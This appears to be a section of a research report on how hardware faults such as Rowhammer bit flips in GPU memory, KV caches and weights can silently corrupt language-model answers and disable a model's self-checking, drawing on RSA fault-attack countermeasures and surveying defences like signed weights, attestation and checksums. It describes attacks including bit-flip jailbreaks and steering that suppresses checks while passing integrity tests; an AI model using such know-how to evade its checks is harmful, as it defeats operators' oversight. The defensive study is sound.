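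Across the four models, the researchers found 387 cases of two flips in the same 16-byte block, which ECC would detect but couldn't correct, and two cases of three flips, which it wouldn't detect. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips, so the risk can vary a great deal even between similar cards.

These totals show the errors ECC would have had to handle, since the researchers could not turn it on for three of the four GPU models, which they rented from a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. They did test the A6000 with ECC on and found 94 errors that the hardware detected and one that it did not. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack took over the host with ECC on for all four cards, but the researchers showed this only for the A6000.

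On that card, ECC turned almost every serious error into a visible failure. But a detected double error stops every program on the GPU and makes the GPU unusable until someone resets it. The A6000 had about one such error an hour, and Lin and colleagues cite research in which recovery on cloud systems took up to 20 minutes. An attacker could use these errors to keep a service offline, but could hardly use them to corrupt its answers in secret.

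After four days of preparation, the researchers could use the single silent error to take full control of the host computer. They judged 26 of the 94 detected errors usable too, because the GPU keeps running for a moment after it detects an error. An attacker who controls the host has the same access as an intruder in the serving system and no longer depends on chance bit flips. The researchers did not tamper with a language model, so the experiment doesn't show what such an attacker could do to its self-checking.

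### NVIDIA's response and data-centre GPUs

NVIDIA issued new guidance on 21 August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), whose security team advises research computing centres, customers should keep ECC on but not treat it as a complete defence. They should also restrict the GPU's access to the host's main memory, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. A driver update alone does not fix the problem, because the weakness is in the hardware.

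NVIDIA expects the restriction on access to the host's memory to block or substantially limit the takeover. The tests on the A6000 partly support this. The takeover through detected errors worked only on a host without the restriction, but the takeover through the silent error worked even with the restriction in place.

NVIDIA also recommends its data-centre products where customers need more assurance. All four vulnerable models use GDDR6 memory. Many data-centre GPUs, including the A100 and H100, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead, and nobody has publicly demonstrated Rowhammer bit flips on a GPU with HBM. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100 with their 2025 attack. They also found none with the stronger attack on an A30, which uses HBM, or on the A10, L4 and L40, which are data-centre GPUs with GDDR6. NVIDIA says the same attack produced no flips in the HBM2e devices tested,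 according to CyberInsider (2026).

These results are reassuring but don't prove that the hardware is immune. The researchers used an attack they had developed for other cards, and they say a more sophisticated one might succeed. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which engineers used specialised equipment to flip bits in HBM2 chips. Newer types of memory, such as the HBM3 in the H100, have some error correction built into the chips, which probably hides single flips. But researchers have got past similar protection in the memory of ordinary processors.

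On the evidence so far, the A100 and other GPUs with HBM are at much lower risk than the four workstation models. Lin and colleagues argue that a triple error would get past the A100's ECC, but they don't show that anyone can cause one there. The Next Web asks whether the A100 is vulnerable after all, since it uses the same class of ECC as the workstation cards, but this confuses getting an error past the ECC with causing the error in the first place.

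### Flipped bits in a language model's weights

Most research on bit flips in models concerns the weights, which affect every answer the model gives. Yamamoto and Matsuura review this work. Several laboratory studies found that a few flips, or even one, can destroy a language model's accuracy. *PrisonBreak* (2025) used 25 flips or fewer to make models comply with requests they should refuse, an attack on their safety checks rather than their self-checking. Most of these studies simulate the flips in software and assume that the attacker can flip any bit. Real Rowhammer attacks can flip only vulnerable bits, and usually in only one direction.

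Random flips do far less damage than chosen ones. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) introduced faults at random places in the computations, weights or KV caches of several language models, ten times for each question. Accuracy fell by at most 4.25% on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01% on tasks that call for longer answers. The studies of chosen flips therefore show something like a worst case, and a tenant with imperfect control would probably do less damage.

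### A flipped bit in the shared cache

Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how much harm a tenant with only partial control could do. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters, on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Every request began with the same standing instructions, and vLLM shared their keys and values between requests without checking whether this data had changed.

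In each trial, the researchers flipped one bit in the stored values of this shared text, either the sign bit or the top fraction bit. They tested both kinds of flip at 30 randomly chosen positions, using only the 3,139 requests that the model had handled correctly before the flip, for a total of 188,340 trials.

The researchers distinguish between answers that change and answers that become wrong. If T is the share of correct answers that change and h is the share that become wrong, then h/T is the proportion of changes that are harmful. The table shows the results for the top fraction bit.

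| Task | Changed, per 1,000 correct answers | Became wrong, per 1,000 | Harmful fraction of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 130 | 2.9 | 0.023 |
| Multiple choice | 640 | 38 | 0.060 |
| Trivia | 5.3 | 3.1 | 0.59 |

Flipping the sign gave almost the same harmful fractions: 0.019, 0.062 and 0.60.

Trivia has by far the highest harmful fraction in the last column, but flips made about twelve times as many multiple-choice answers wrong as trivia answers. Trivia answers hardly ever changed, but when they did, the change was usually an error. This is probably because a trivia answer is only a few words long, so most changes make it wrong, whereas a program can be written in many ways that all work.

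The coding and trivia results are less certain than the others. The coding result is based on 20 harmful trials on only four problems, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.062. The trivia result is probably too high because the automatic scoring rejected some correct answers with unexpected wording, such as "Tamar River" instead of "Tamar". When the researchers read the answers themselves, the harmful fraction fell from 0.59 to 0.47.

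The total damage also depends on how many requests read the corrupted block. If N of them would otherwise get a correct answer, the expected number of wrong answers is h × N. For N = 10,000, one flip would cause about 380 errors in multiple choice but about 30 in coding or trivia. N could be large. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite one large provider's records, in which requests still reused some blocks of standing instructions after 20 hours, although 99% of all cached blocks were last used within 97 seconds.

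These results are for the first message in a conversation. In later messages, the model can reuse much of what it computed before the flip. With this reuse, the error rate on trivia was about half as high, but there was no clear difference on the other tasks.

### Why the wrong answers look ordinary

The model in this experiment always chose the most likely next token, so a small disturbance could change the text only where the top two tokens were almost equally likely. After the first change, the rest of the text could also differ, but the model usually still reached the correct answer on questions it could answer reliably.

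To find out which questions were at risk, Yamamoto and Matsuura had the model answer each one 16 times without any flip, with some randomness in its choice of words. They called a question fragile if at least one answer was wrong. Only 11% of the trivia questions were fragile, but they accounted for every harmful trivia trial. In multiple choice, about half of the trials involved fragile questions, and these accounted for 627 of the 659 harmful trials. They had predicted this pattern and tested it on new questions.

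A bit flip mostly causes mistakes on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong anyway, so the fault is hard to recognise from any single answer. An unusual number of errors might reveal it, but only if the operator knew the correct answers and how many errors to expect.

Even the number of changed answers may look normal after a flip. Servers process requests in batches, and a different mix of requests can slightly alter the rounding of the model's numbers. Without any flip, changing the mix changed 11% of the coding answers, close to the 13% for a flip, but made none of them wrong. In multiple choice, it made 1.5% of the answers wrong, compared with 3.8% for a flip.

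Checking the format of the answers would catch some of the damage. The researchers required the model to end each answer with a particular marker, which was missing from 303 of the 659 harmful multiple-choice trials but present in every wrong answer in coding and trivia. Flips of the top exponent bit were much easier to notice because, at two of the three positions tested, they made the answers incoherent.

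In a separate test of refusals, the standing instructions told the model to decline requests for medical advice. For 11 of the 30 positions, flipping the top fraction bit led the model to decline properly and then give a medical opinion anyway. In one case it suggested that a stiff neck might come from a pillow or sleeping position. A filter that looks only for a refusal at the start would pass these replies. But all the failures came from two of the 89 requests, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

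Yamamoto and Matsuura conclude that operators should check the cached blocks directly, for example with checksums, instead of relying on the answers to reveal a fault.

### Is the attack plausible?

Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers in April 2026 and proposed a patch. The maintainers declined the patch because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments.

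Much of the evidence supports them. Nobody has publicly shown a Rowhammer flip in a long-lived cache block that many requests share. The closest published attack, *CacheTrap* (2026), reached only the short-lived cache of a single request. Yamamoto and Matsuura themselves rate their attack at only 5.3 on the standard ten-point scale for software vulnerabilities, or 2.5 if it is limited to flips that leave the text coherent. The attacker can't choose which answers go wrong or what they say, and no single flip in the experiment made more than 5.8% of the correct answers wrong.

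However, vulnerable cards can be rented without ECC. Lin and colleagues rented three of their four card models from a cloud provider that gave customers no way to turn ECC on. They worked only in virtual machines that they controlled, so this doesn't prove that strangers share those cards. But a model with 8 billion weights fits easily on one A6000, so a small host could well run one on such a card.

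GPUThor, made public four months after the report to the maintainers, weakens the argument that ECC makes such attacks impossible. It doesn't make a hidden attack on the cache much more likely, because almost all the serious errors on the A6000 with ECC on led to a crash. The maintainers' view is reasonable for a model that has its GPU to itself or runs on a data-centre GPU with HBM, but harder to defend for a shared workstation card with ECC off.

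### Would written reasoning help?

Yamamoto and Matsuura kept the model's reasoning mode off, so they didn't measure self-checking. Their earlier study of the same kind of fault included a distilled reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A flip changed its answers about as often as it changed Qwen3-8B's, but they didn't count how many answers became wrong.

In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) tested language models under random bit flips, including models that write a chain of thought. They found that accuracy scores could make a model look resilient even when the quality of its text had fallen significantly. The faults also did more damage on tasks that call for more complex reasoning. However, complex tasks differ from simple ones in many ways, so this result doesn't show whether written reasoning makes a model more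 or less resilient. To find out, researchers would have to give one model the same questions and the same faults, with and without its written reasoning.

A long chain of thought gives a fault more opportunities to change a token, but it also gives the model more opportunities to detect a mistake. Von Recum and colleagues found that reasoning models usually recover from a single wrong step. In their experiments, though, the mistake was only in the text, and the model's later computation was sound. A flipped bit in a shared block stays there, and the model can read that block again for every token it writes, including when it checks its work.

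## How do engineers protect a check from the faults it is meant to catch?

If a fault persists while a model checks its work, the check may be faulty too. Designers of cryptographic hardware have worked on this problem since 1997. They repeat the check, carry it out by a different calculation, make it hard to skip, and withhold the output if the results disagree. Researchers have proved how many faults some of these designs can withstand. The principles are useful for language models, but the proofs don't apply to them, mainly because a single disturbance can affect both a model's reasoning and every check it makes of that reasoning.

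### One wrong signature can reveal a key

RSA is a widely used method of signing digital messages. The signer chooses two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product N and a public exponent e. A secret exponent d completes the key. To sign a message M, written as a number, the signer computes S. Anyone can then check S against M:

S = M^d mod N

S^e mod N = M

Here "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. The method is secure only if nobody else can work out p and q from N.

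Suppose, with toy numbers, that p = 5 and q = 11, so N = 55, and that e = 3 and d = 27. The signature of the message 2 is 18, the remainder when 2^27 is divided by 55. To check it, the recipient cubes 18 to get 5,832 and divides by 55, which leaves a remainder of 2, the original message.

Most devices use a shortcut that makes signing about four times faster. They compute one half of the signature with p and the other with q, then combine the halves using the Chinese remainder theorem. In the example, the halves are 3 and 7, which combine to give 18, the only number below 55 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 and 7 when divided by 11.

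Now suppose a fault changes the 7 to an 8. The combined signature becomes 8, which is still right for the prime 5 but wrong for 11. The cube of 8 leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 55, instead of 2. The difference, 15, shares the factor 5 with 55, so anyone who sees the faulty signature and knows the message can find the secret primes. The attack also works on real keys, because finding a common factor of two numbers is easy even when they are hundreds of digits long.

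Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton described this weakness in *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults* (1997). Their original attack compared a faulty signature with a correct one, but Arjen Lenstra then pointed out that it needed only the faulty signature and the message. In an expanded version, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001), they called their attacks theoretical and said they knew of no published physical experiments. A rare accidental fault could also expose the key of a certificate authority, an organisation that uses its signatures to vouch for the identity of others.

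### Checking before release

The natural remedy is for the device to check each signature before releasing it. It cubes 18, gets 2, and releases the signature. When it cubes 8 and gets 17, it withholds the signature and reports an error.

A US government standard of the time already required security devices to run certain self-tests. Boneh and colleagues argued that a device must also verify each value it computes, because it can pass its self-tests and still suffer a brief fault while signing.

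They also identified a kind of fault that this remedy can't catch. In some protocols for proving identity, a device stores a secret random number while it waits for a challenge from the other party. If a fault changes the number during the wait, the device computes its response correctly but from the wrong number, so verifying the computation doesn't reveal the fault. They therefore recommended also protecting the memory with extra bits that reveal errors, as ECC does. A corrupted block in a model's KV cache poses a similar problem, because the model's later computation can be correct even when it starts from wrong data.

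### The check is a computation too

Checking a signature before release can also fail if a fault disturbs the comparison. In many programs, the result depends on a single processor bit, the zero flag, which records whether two values matched. A fault that changes this bit, or makes the processor skip the instruction that reads it, can let a bad signature through.

Kim and Quisquater (2007), in *Fault Attacks for CRT Based RSA*, reported what they believed was the first public physical experiment with two faults in one run. They had physical access to a small microcontroller that computed RSA signatures using a protection scheme published in 2005. They briefly disturbed its power supply, first to corrupt one half of a signature and then to make the chip skip the last protective step. The chip released the faulty signature, and they recovered the secret primes from it. Their key had only 128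 bits, far fewer than real keys. The second fault was harder to produce than the first, and the chip sometimes froze.

Rauzy's 2014 slides, *Countermeasures Against HO Fault Attacks*, cite a second practical demonstration of multiple faults, made with lasers in 2010. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) uses emulation to evaluate attacks on CHERI, a newer processor design with built-in memory protection. The attacks include faults that skip CHERI's checks.

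### Making a check harder to defeat

Engineers knew about faults in chips long before they worried about attackers causing them. According to *The Sorcerer's Apprentice Guide to Fault Attacks* (Bar-El, Choukri and colleagues, 2004), engineers noticed in the 1970s that radioactive particles caused errors in chips, and the aerospace industry's concern about faults in airborne electronics prompted further research. The survey describes ways of causing faults, attacks that use them and countermeasures, but it does not prove how many faults each countermeasure withstands.

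**Repeating the check** forces an attacker to disturb it more than once. If a device runs every check three times, an attacker needs one fault to corrupt the signature and three more to get past the checks. This assumes that each fault defeats only one check.

**Independent computation** guards against a fault that affects both the result and the check. The simplest form of redundancy is to compute the signature twice and compare the results, but Kim and Quisquater point out that this misses permanent errors, since a damaged circuit or stored number can corrupt both results in the same way. Verifying the signature with the public exponent is better because it is a different calculation, but it can double the computing time if the exponent is large, and some devices have no access to the exponent while they sign.

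The cryptographer Adi Shamir proposed a method in 1997 that needs less computation, in which the device carries a checksum through the calculation. The device picks a small number r and computes the two halves with p × r and q × r instead of p and q. The halves should then leave the same remainder when divided by r. With r = 7, the halves in the example become 8 and 29, which both leave 1. If a fault changes the 29 to 30, the remainders are 1 and 2, and the device reports an error. If a fault changes the 29 to 36, the device misses the error, because 36 also leaves 1. About one random error in seven would go undetected with this r, but with an r of 32 bits, as in real designs, the figure is about one in four billion.

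**Control-flow protection** ensures that the program runs every step in the right order. For example, a 2005 design by Christophe Giraud checks that nothing has altered the counter tracking the calculation's progress. Random delays can also help by making faults harder to time. *Secure Cryptographic Algorithm Implementation on Embedded Platforms* (Tunstall, 2007) develops a version that takes less time and gives better protection.

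**Infective designs** have no yes-or-no decision to disturb. Instead of comparing two numbers a and b and then deciding what to do, the device computes:

c = (a − b + 1) mod r

output = S^c mod N

If a and b leave the same remainder, c is 1 and the signature is unchanged. Otherwise c usually has another value, which scrambles the signature. The table continues the example with r = 7.

| | Halves compared | c | Signature before this step | Output |
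|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 29 and 8 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| One half wrong | 30 and 8 | 2 | 8 | 8^2 mod 55 = 9 |

The cube of 9 leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 55, and 14 − 2 = 12 shares no factor greater than 1 with 55. The simple attack therefore fails, even though the device never identified a fault.

Several infective designs have turned out to be insecure. In one, an attacker could guess c and allow for it. Kim and Quisquater defeated another by skipping the step that scrambles the signature. Their remedy adds a random number before combining the halves and removes it only after the check. An attacker who skips the last step then gets a value that is useless without the random number.

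### What the proofs cover

For years, engineers judged these designs by argument and by trying to break them. *A Formal Proof of Countermeasures Against Fault Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA* (Rauzy and Guilley, 2014) describes a program that tries every possible fault on an abstract description of the calculation. A fault could set any intermediate value to zero or to a random number. The table shows how many single faults exposed the key.

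| Design | Possible faults | Exposed the key when random | Exposed the key when zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Shamir's | 31 | 10 | 9 |
| Aumüller and colleagues' (2002) | 52 | 0 | 0 |

Shamir's design has about as many dangerous faults as an unprotected one. It checks the two halves but not the step that combines them, and its extra calculations give an attacker more places to interfere. The 2002 design by Christian Aumüller and colleagues also checks the combination. It withstood all 120 possible faults even when Rauzy and Guilley included temporary ones, which affect a value only when the device reads it.

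The result holds for one fault. Two faults can break Aumüller's design if one of them makes a check pass wrongly by setting a value to zero. If the checks are also protected, an attacker needs three faults. The proof also assumes that an attacker can't change the order in which the program's steps run.

In a second paper, *Countermeasures Against High-Order Fault-Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA* (Rauzy and Guilley, 2014), they relaxed that assumption. They argue that a skipped instruction has the same effect as a fault in the data, because it leaves behind a zero, a random value or a failed condition. They then prove two results about designs that withstand any single fault:

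- Such a design also withstands any number of random faults, because a random value almost never makes a check pass.
- If an attacker can also set values to zero or skip instructions, no fixed number of checks is enough for every attack. A device that makes each check n times withstands n faults.

Rauzy and Guilley also show that every design with yes-or-no tests has an infective equivalent, and vice versa. Neither kind is safer in principle, but they recommend infective designs because skipping one instruction is usually easier than forcing a large number to zero. Even so, they broke a 2005 infective design meant to withstand two faults. The version they analysed included a random number like the one Kim and Quisquater had proposed. One fault corrupted half of the signature, and the other corrupted its checksum so that the two agreed.

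These proofs assume an attacker who can time a fault precisely but can't choose which bit it changes. They also assume that a random error never passes a checksum, though there is a tiny chance that it will. And they cover only the exposure of the key. Aumüller's design doesn't detect a fault in the last step, which returns the signature, because the resulting wrong signature is useless to an attacker, whereas a wrong answer from a language model is itself harmful.

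Later tools model skipped instructions directly. *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025) adds an extra path to a program for every branch that a fault could skip, so that analysing the new program also covers those faults.

Adding checks without understanding them is risky. Rauzy and Guilley blame many of the failures on trial and error, since designers kept adding checks until they could no longer find a problem. They reduced one corrected design from nine checks to three and proved that the smaller version was secure. A countermeasure can also create a new weakness. Usuba's *SKIVA, Flexible and Modular Side-channel and Fault Countermeasures* (2020) notes that storing exact copies of data to reveal faults can leak more about that data than storing inverted copies. Similarly, Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that language models became easier to steer after being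 trained to detect steering.

### Why the guarantees don't extend to language models

*How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (Breier and Hou, 2022) lists neural networks alongside cryptographic keys as targets of fault injection. The physical faults may be similar, but the two targets differ in three ways that matter for checking.

The test for an RSA signature is exact, so it accepts every correct signature and rejects every wrong one unless something disturbs it. Most questions people ask a language model have no such test, and the model's own check is a judgement that can be wrong even when the hardware works correctly. For some tasks, though, a short program can check the answer. It can confirm, for example, that 40 × 14 / 20 is 28, whatever has happened to the model that proposed it. An external check like this can give assurance close to that of the RSA test, but only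 for what the program tests.

The RSA calculation is also small enough to test exhaustively. Aumüller's design has only a few dozen intermediate values, so Rauzy and Guilley could examine all 52 possible faults. A language model has billions of weights and computes new activations for every token. Even the large simulation by Yamamoto and Matsuura sampled only 30 positions in the cache. Sampling can estimate how often a fault does harm, but it can't rule out a harmful fault elsewhere.

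The most important difference is that a model's self-check uses the same weights, and many of the same activations, as the reasoning it checks. In the RSA proofs, an attacker needs a separate fault to defeat each check. Someone who steers a model's activations at every token can disturb the reasoning and all the checks with one change. So the rule that n checks withstand n faults does not hold for the model, however many times it rechecks its reasoning.

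A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let m be the chance that one check misses an error, and let s be the chance that something disables all the checks at once. If the checks are otherwise independent, the chance that n of them all miss the error is:

missed = s + (1 − s) × m^n

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each check misses 20% of errors. Three independent checks would together miss only 0.8%. If a single disturbance also has a 10% chance of disabling all three, they would miss 10.7%, and adding more checks with the same weakness could not bring the figure below 10%.

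### Which principles still help

Independence is the most valuable principle to carry over to reasoning models, but it comes in degrees. If the same model is asked again on the same machine, one fault can corrupt both answers, just as a damaged chip can compute the same wrong signature twice. A second copy of the model on another machine would not be affected by a bit flip or steering applied to the first, but it would share the first copy's training, so it could make the same ordinary mistakes or be misled by the same document. A different model would share fewer weaknesses with the first, and a calculator or a unit test would share fewer still.

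Experiments by McKenzie and colleagues suggest that even a second copy of the same model is a useful check, because an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B corrected off-topic answers more often than the steered copy did.

Redundant checks are useful to the extent that they are independent. Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning models often repeat the same answer several times before stopping, but a fault that persists throughout the response could affect every repetition. One check outside the model may be more useful than several inside it.

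Failing closed means that a system withholds its output unless a check succeeds. NCC Group's *Software based fault injection countermeasures* advises programmers to remove any path that lets a program continue after a failed check. It also recommends that a device halt or reset when redundant operations disagree. Some devices halt by entering an endless loop, but a fault can break the program out of it.

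Ordinary self-checking fails open, meaning that the model still gives an answer when the check is disabled. A model interrupts itself only when it notices an error, so if someone suppresses the checking, the result looks the same as if the model had found nothing wrong. The small CountDown model is an exception, because it learned to stop only after writing that an attempt worked. With its checking disabled, it kept searching, so the failure was obvious.

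An operator can build the same property into the system around a model by releasing an answer only after a separate check approves it, and by treating a missing verdict as a failure. This causes more problems for a language model than for RSA. A device that withholds a faulty signature can compute another, and it rejects a signature only when a fault has occurred. A check on a language model will sometimes reject good answers even without a fault, and an attacker who can't get a wrong answer past the check may still be able to trigger enough rejections to make the service useless.

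## Which defences are realistic for a model served by its developer or a host?

A developer or host that controls its own servers can prevent or detect most tampering with stored data with modest overhead. It can verify the weights before loading them, keep strangers off its GPUs and add checksums to the KV cache. These measures help confirm that the data in memory is what the software wrote, but they don't show that the model still checks its work. An intruder who steers the activations, or a user who sends misleading text, may stop that checking without altering any stored data. Only an external check of the answer covers those cases well, and many tasks have no reliable external check.

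### Signed and hashed weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Changing even one bit of the file changes the digest. A publisher signs the digest with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the file hasn't changed since.

A model usually consists of many files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open standard that lists the digest of every file and puts one signature on the whole list. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue this way since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The host still has to run the verification.

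A valid signature shows only where a model came from, so a model whose self-checking was weakened before the publisher signed it will still pass the signature check. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, and argues that possible insider attacks are a reason to verify a model before each use.

Hashing a model's weights can be slow. GPT2-XL, an old model with about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. At the same rate, a model 100 times as large would take up to about 43 minutes. Gan and Ghodsi's system splits the model into blocks, hashes them in parallel on the GPU, then combines the digests, for example in pairs until one remains. It was up to 269 times faster than hashing on an ordinary processor. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes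 a similar method that handles models too large for the GPU's memory by loading them in pieces.

Gan and Ghodsi assume that any tampering happens before the weights reach the GPU. A host could repeat the hash while the model runs, which would catch a flipped bit or an edited weight in memory, but not changes to the activations or the KV cache.

### Attested hardware

A customer can't normally see what software a host is running, but can check it if the host uses a trusted execution environment. The hardware isolates this part of the machine from everything else on it, including the operating system and its administrators. When the environment starts, the hardware measures the software loaded into it and signs the result. This process, called attestation, lets a customer compare the measurement with the expected one before sending a question.

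*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests a combination of Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs designed to protect the weights, activations and KV cache in this way. If the protection works, someone who takes over the host's operating system cannot steer the model by writing to its memory.

But attestation covers only the software present at launch. If the approved software contains a steering vector, or a bug that lets an intruder in later, the measurement will still match. The approved software also needs to verify any weights it loads after launch. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection works and measured only its overhead, so their study doesn't show whether it would stop a skilled intruder or a Rowhammer flip in GPU memory.

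In tests of the same models on the same machine, turning the protection on reduced tokens per second by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with standard serving software. The larger loss was mostly because every instruction to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test, sending a whole step's instructions together cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. The loss also fell as answers got longer, so it should be smaller for reasoning models, which tend to write long outputs.

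Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, but other researchers also found fairly small performance losses. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a loss of 4% to 8% on the older H100 GPU. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the loss on the H200 was high for small batches and short inputs but shrank as batches and inputs grew. The hardware is on the market and runs common serving software, so hosts can adopt it now.

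### Separating tenants

A tenant can use Rowhammer against a model only by running programs on the same GPU, so the simplest defence is to give the model a GPU to itself. Some GPUs can also divide their memory between tenants in hardware, but Yamamoto and Matsuura note that the vulnerable RTX A6000 and A4000 can't. GPUThor bypassed error correction (ECC) on the A6000, so a dedicated GPU is a stronger defence than ECC alone. However, if a small model doesn't need the whole GPU, the rest of its capacity sits idle.

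Hosts can also stop customers from sharing cached text. In vLLM, a request can include an optional value called a cache salt, and only requests with the same salt can share a cached block. vLLM's developers added the salt to prevent customers from learning about each other's prompts through timing. It also limits how many people a flipped bit affects, but doesn't prevent or detect the flip. Each group of users with the same salt needs its own copy of the shared text, which has to be computed and stored separately, so giving every user a different salt would lose most of the benefit of sharing.

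### Checksums on KV cache blocks

In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura describe a more direct defence, which added about 100 lines of code to vLLM. When vLLM finishes a shared block, the code computes a digest of all the block's keys and values. It computes the digest again whenever another request reuses the block. If the two digests differ, vLLM discards the block and recomputes it from the weights.

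The check caught all 120 bit flips that the researchers introduced and gave no false alarms in 3,000 requests without a flip. A flip that occurs after the check can still affect one batch of requests. At the error rate in their multiple-choice test, a batch of 32 would contain about one extra wrong answer.

The researchers found no measurable slowdown, but they sent one request at a time to a machine whose processor and GPU share the same memory. On an ordinary server, each check would have to copy about 2.25 MiB from the GPU for every block of 16 tokens, or about 280 MiB per request for standing instructions of 2,000 tokens. Hashing on the GPU would avoid most of the copying.

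The code computes the digest from whatever the block holds at the time, so if someone is already steering the model, the altered keys and values get a valid digest. An intruder in the serving system might also replace both the block and its digest. The defence therefore works mainly against tenants and accidental faults, and the researchers tested it only on single flips. vLLM doesn't include it because its maintainers declined the patch. Recomputing shared blocks at fixed intervals is simpler, and it limits how long a fault can last but doesn't detect it.

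### Checksums on matrix multiplication

Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying matrices of weights by activations. A checksum can test each multiplication without repeating it. Take a small example:

(1, 2) · (5, 6) = 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17

(3, 4) · (5, 6) = 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

The matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), so its columns add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these column sums by the same input gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56, which matches 17 + 39. In general, for a matrix W and an input x, the check compares two ways of reaching the same total:

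Σ_i (Σ_j W_ij x_j) = Σ_j (Σ_i W_ij) x_j

Suppose a bit flip turns the 4 into 12. The second output becomes 87, and the outputs add up to 104 instead of 56, which reveals the fault. The table shows what happens when the change comes at a different point.

| Change | Outputs | Sum of outputs when checked | Checksum | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 and 39 | 56 | 56 | No fault |
| 4 becomes 12 after the column sums are ready | 17 and 87 | 104 | 56 | Yes |
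| 4 becomes 12 before anyone adds up the columns | 17 and 87 | 104 | 104 | No |
| The input 6 becomes 7 before the multiplication | 19 and 43 | 62 | 62 | No |
| The output 39 becomes 50 after the check | 17 and 50 | 56 | 56 | No |

The third row shows why a host should compute the column sums from verified weights and store them. The last two rows show why the check misses activation steering. Steering changes the numbers between multiplications, so each multiplication is still correct for the input it receives, and steering that suppresses self-checking would pass the check.

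In practice, the checks also need a tolerance, because the two totals rarely match exactly after rounding. The usual formula for the tolerance doesn't work for bfloat16. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, instead measured the mismatches in 20,000 fault-free multiplications of random matrices and used them to estimate a tolerance that would give one false alarm per million multiplications. A model that does 250 such multiplications each time it runs would still get a false alarm about once in 4,000 runs.

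With this tolerance, the check caught 76% of single flips in the exponent, short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. It caught 78% of flips in the sign bit, 5% of those in the upper part of the fraction and none of the 600 cases with flips in the lowest part. Khosla tested only random bit flips in the results. The check may do worse in real hardware. Khosla cites a study by Ma and colleagues (2025) in which checksums missed the errors on 14 of 15 faulty production machines.

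In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026), Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues tested checksums inside four language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, again with random flips. Neither the checksums nor an alternative that needs less computation gave a false alarm. In timing tests on related models, checksums slowed the computation by about 6% to 13%. The checksums didn't cover the multiplications inside the attention calculation, because the software combines these with other steps.

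The cheaper alternative uses the fact that an output can't exceed the length of the row times the length of the input:

|w·x| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖x‖

In the example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and the input has length 7.81, so the output can't exceed 39.05. The test therefore accepts the correct 39 and rejects the faulty 87. But it would also accept a faulty 30, and in practice the limit is usually much looser. Even so, the test was 99% as good as checksums at catching faults in the four models and added less than 5% overhead. It was only 55% as good in the part of a mixture-of-experts model that routes each token to a section of the network, where small errors matter more.

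Both methods missed some faults that changed the model's text, partly because the KV cache stored the wrong numbers and the model kept reading them. *Not All Errors Are Equal* proposes protecting only selected layers, because full coverage takes a lot of engineering and adds memory traffic. These methods are still research prototypes, useful for finding failing hardware but offering little protection against someone who deliberately alters activations.

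### Hardening and repairing the weights

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, try to make bit flips in the weights less harmful. A few of a model's activations are much larger than the rest. In one small model, the largest in a layer was about 6, while most of the others were between −0.2 and 0.2. The damage from a wrong weight depends on the activation it multiplies:

change in output = activation × change in weight

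The method spreads each large activation over many positions before the multiplication, and adjusts the weights in advance so that the result stays the same apart from rounding. One round of mixing turns the pair (a, 0) into (a/√2, a/√2). Ten rounds spread the activation over 1,024 positions, each with 1/32 of the original value, so no single weight multiplies a very large number.

Liu and Chen tested the method on eight open-weight models with 125 million to 14 billion weights, none of them a reasoning model. They counted a model as failed when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100. The undamaged Llama-2-7B scores about 5.

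| Faults | No defence | Rotated Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips, 1,000 trials on each of four models | Failed in 0.1% to 3.4% of trials | No failures |
| Up to 100 flips chosen by an attacker who has the weights but doesn't know the defence's settings | All eight models failed within 2 to 18 flips | Two models failed, at 79 and 99 flips |
| Recreating three known one-bit faults with full knowledge of the defence | 1 flip | 1,906 to 12,197 flips |

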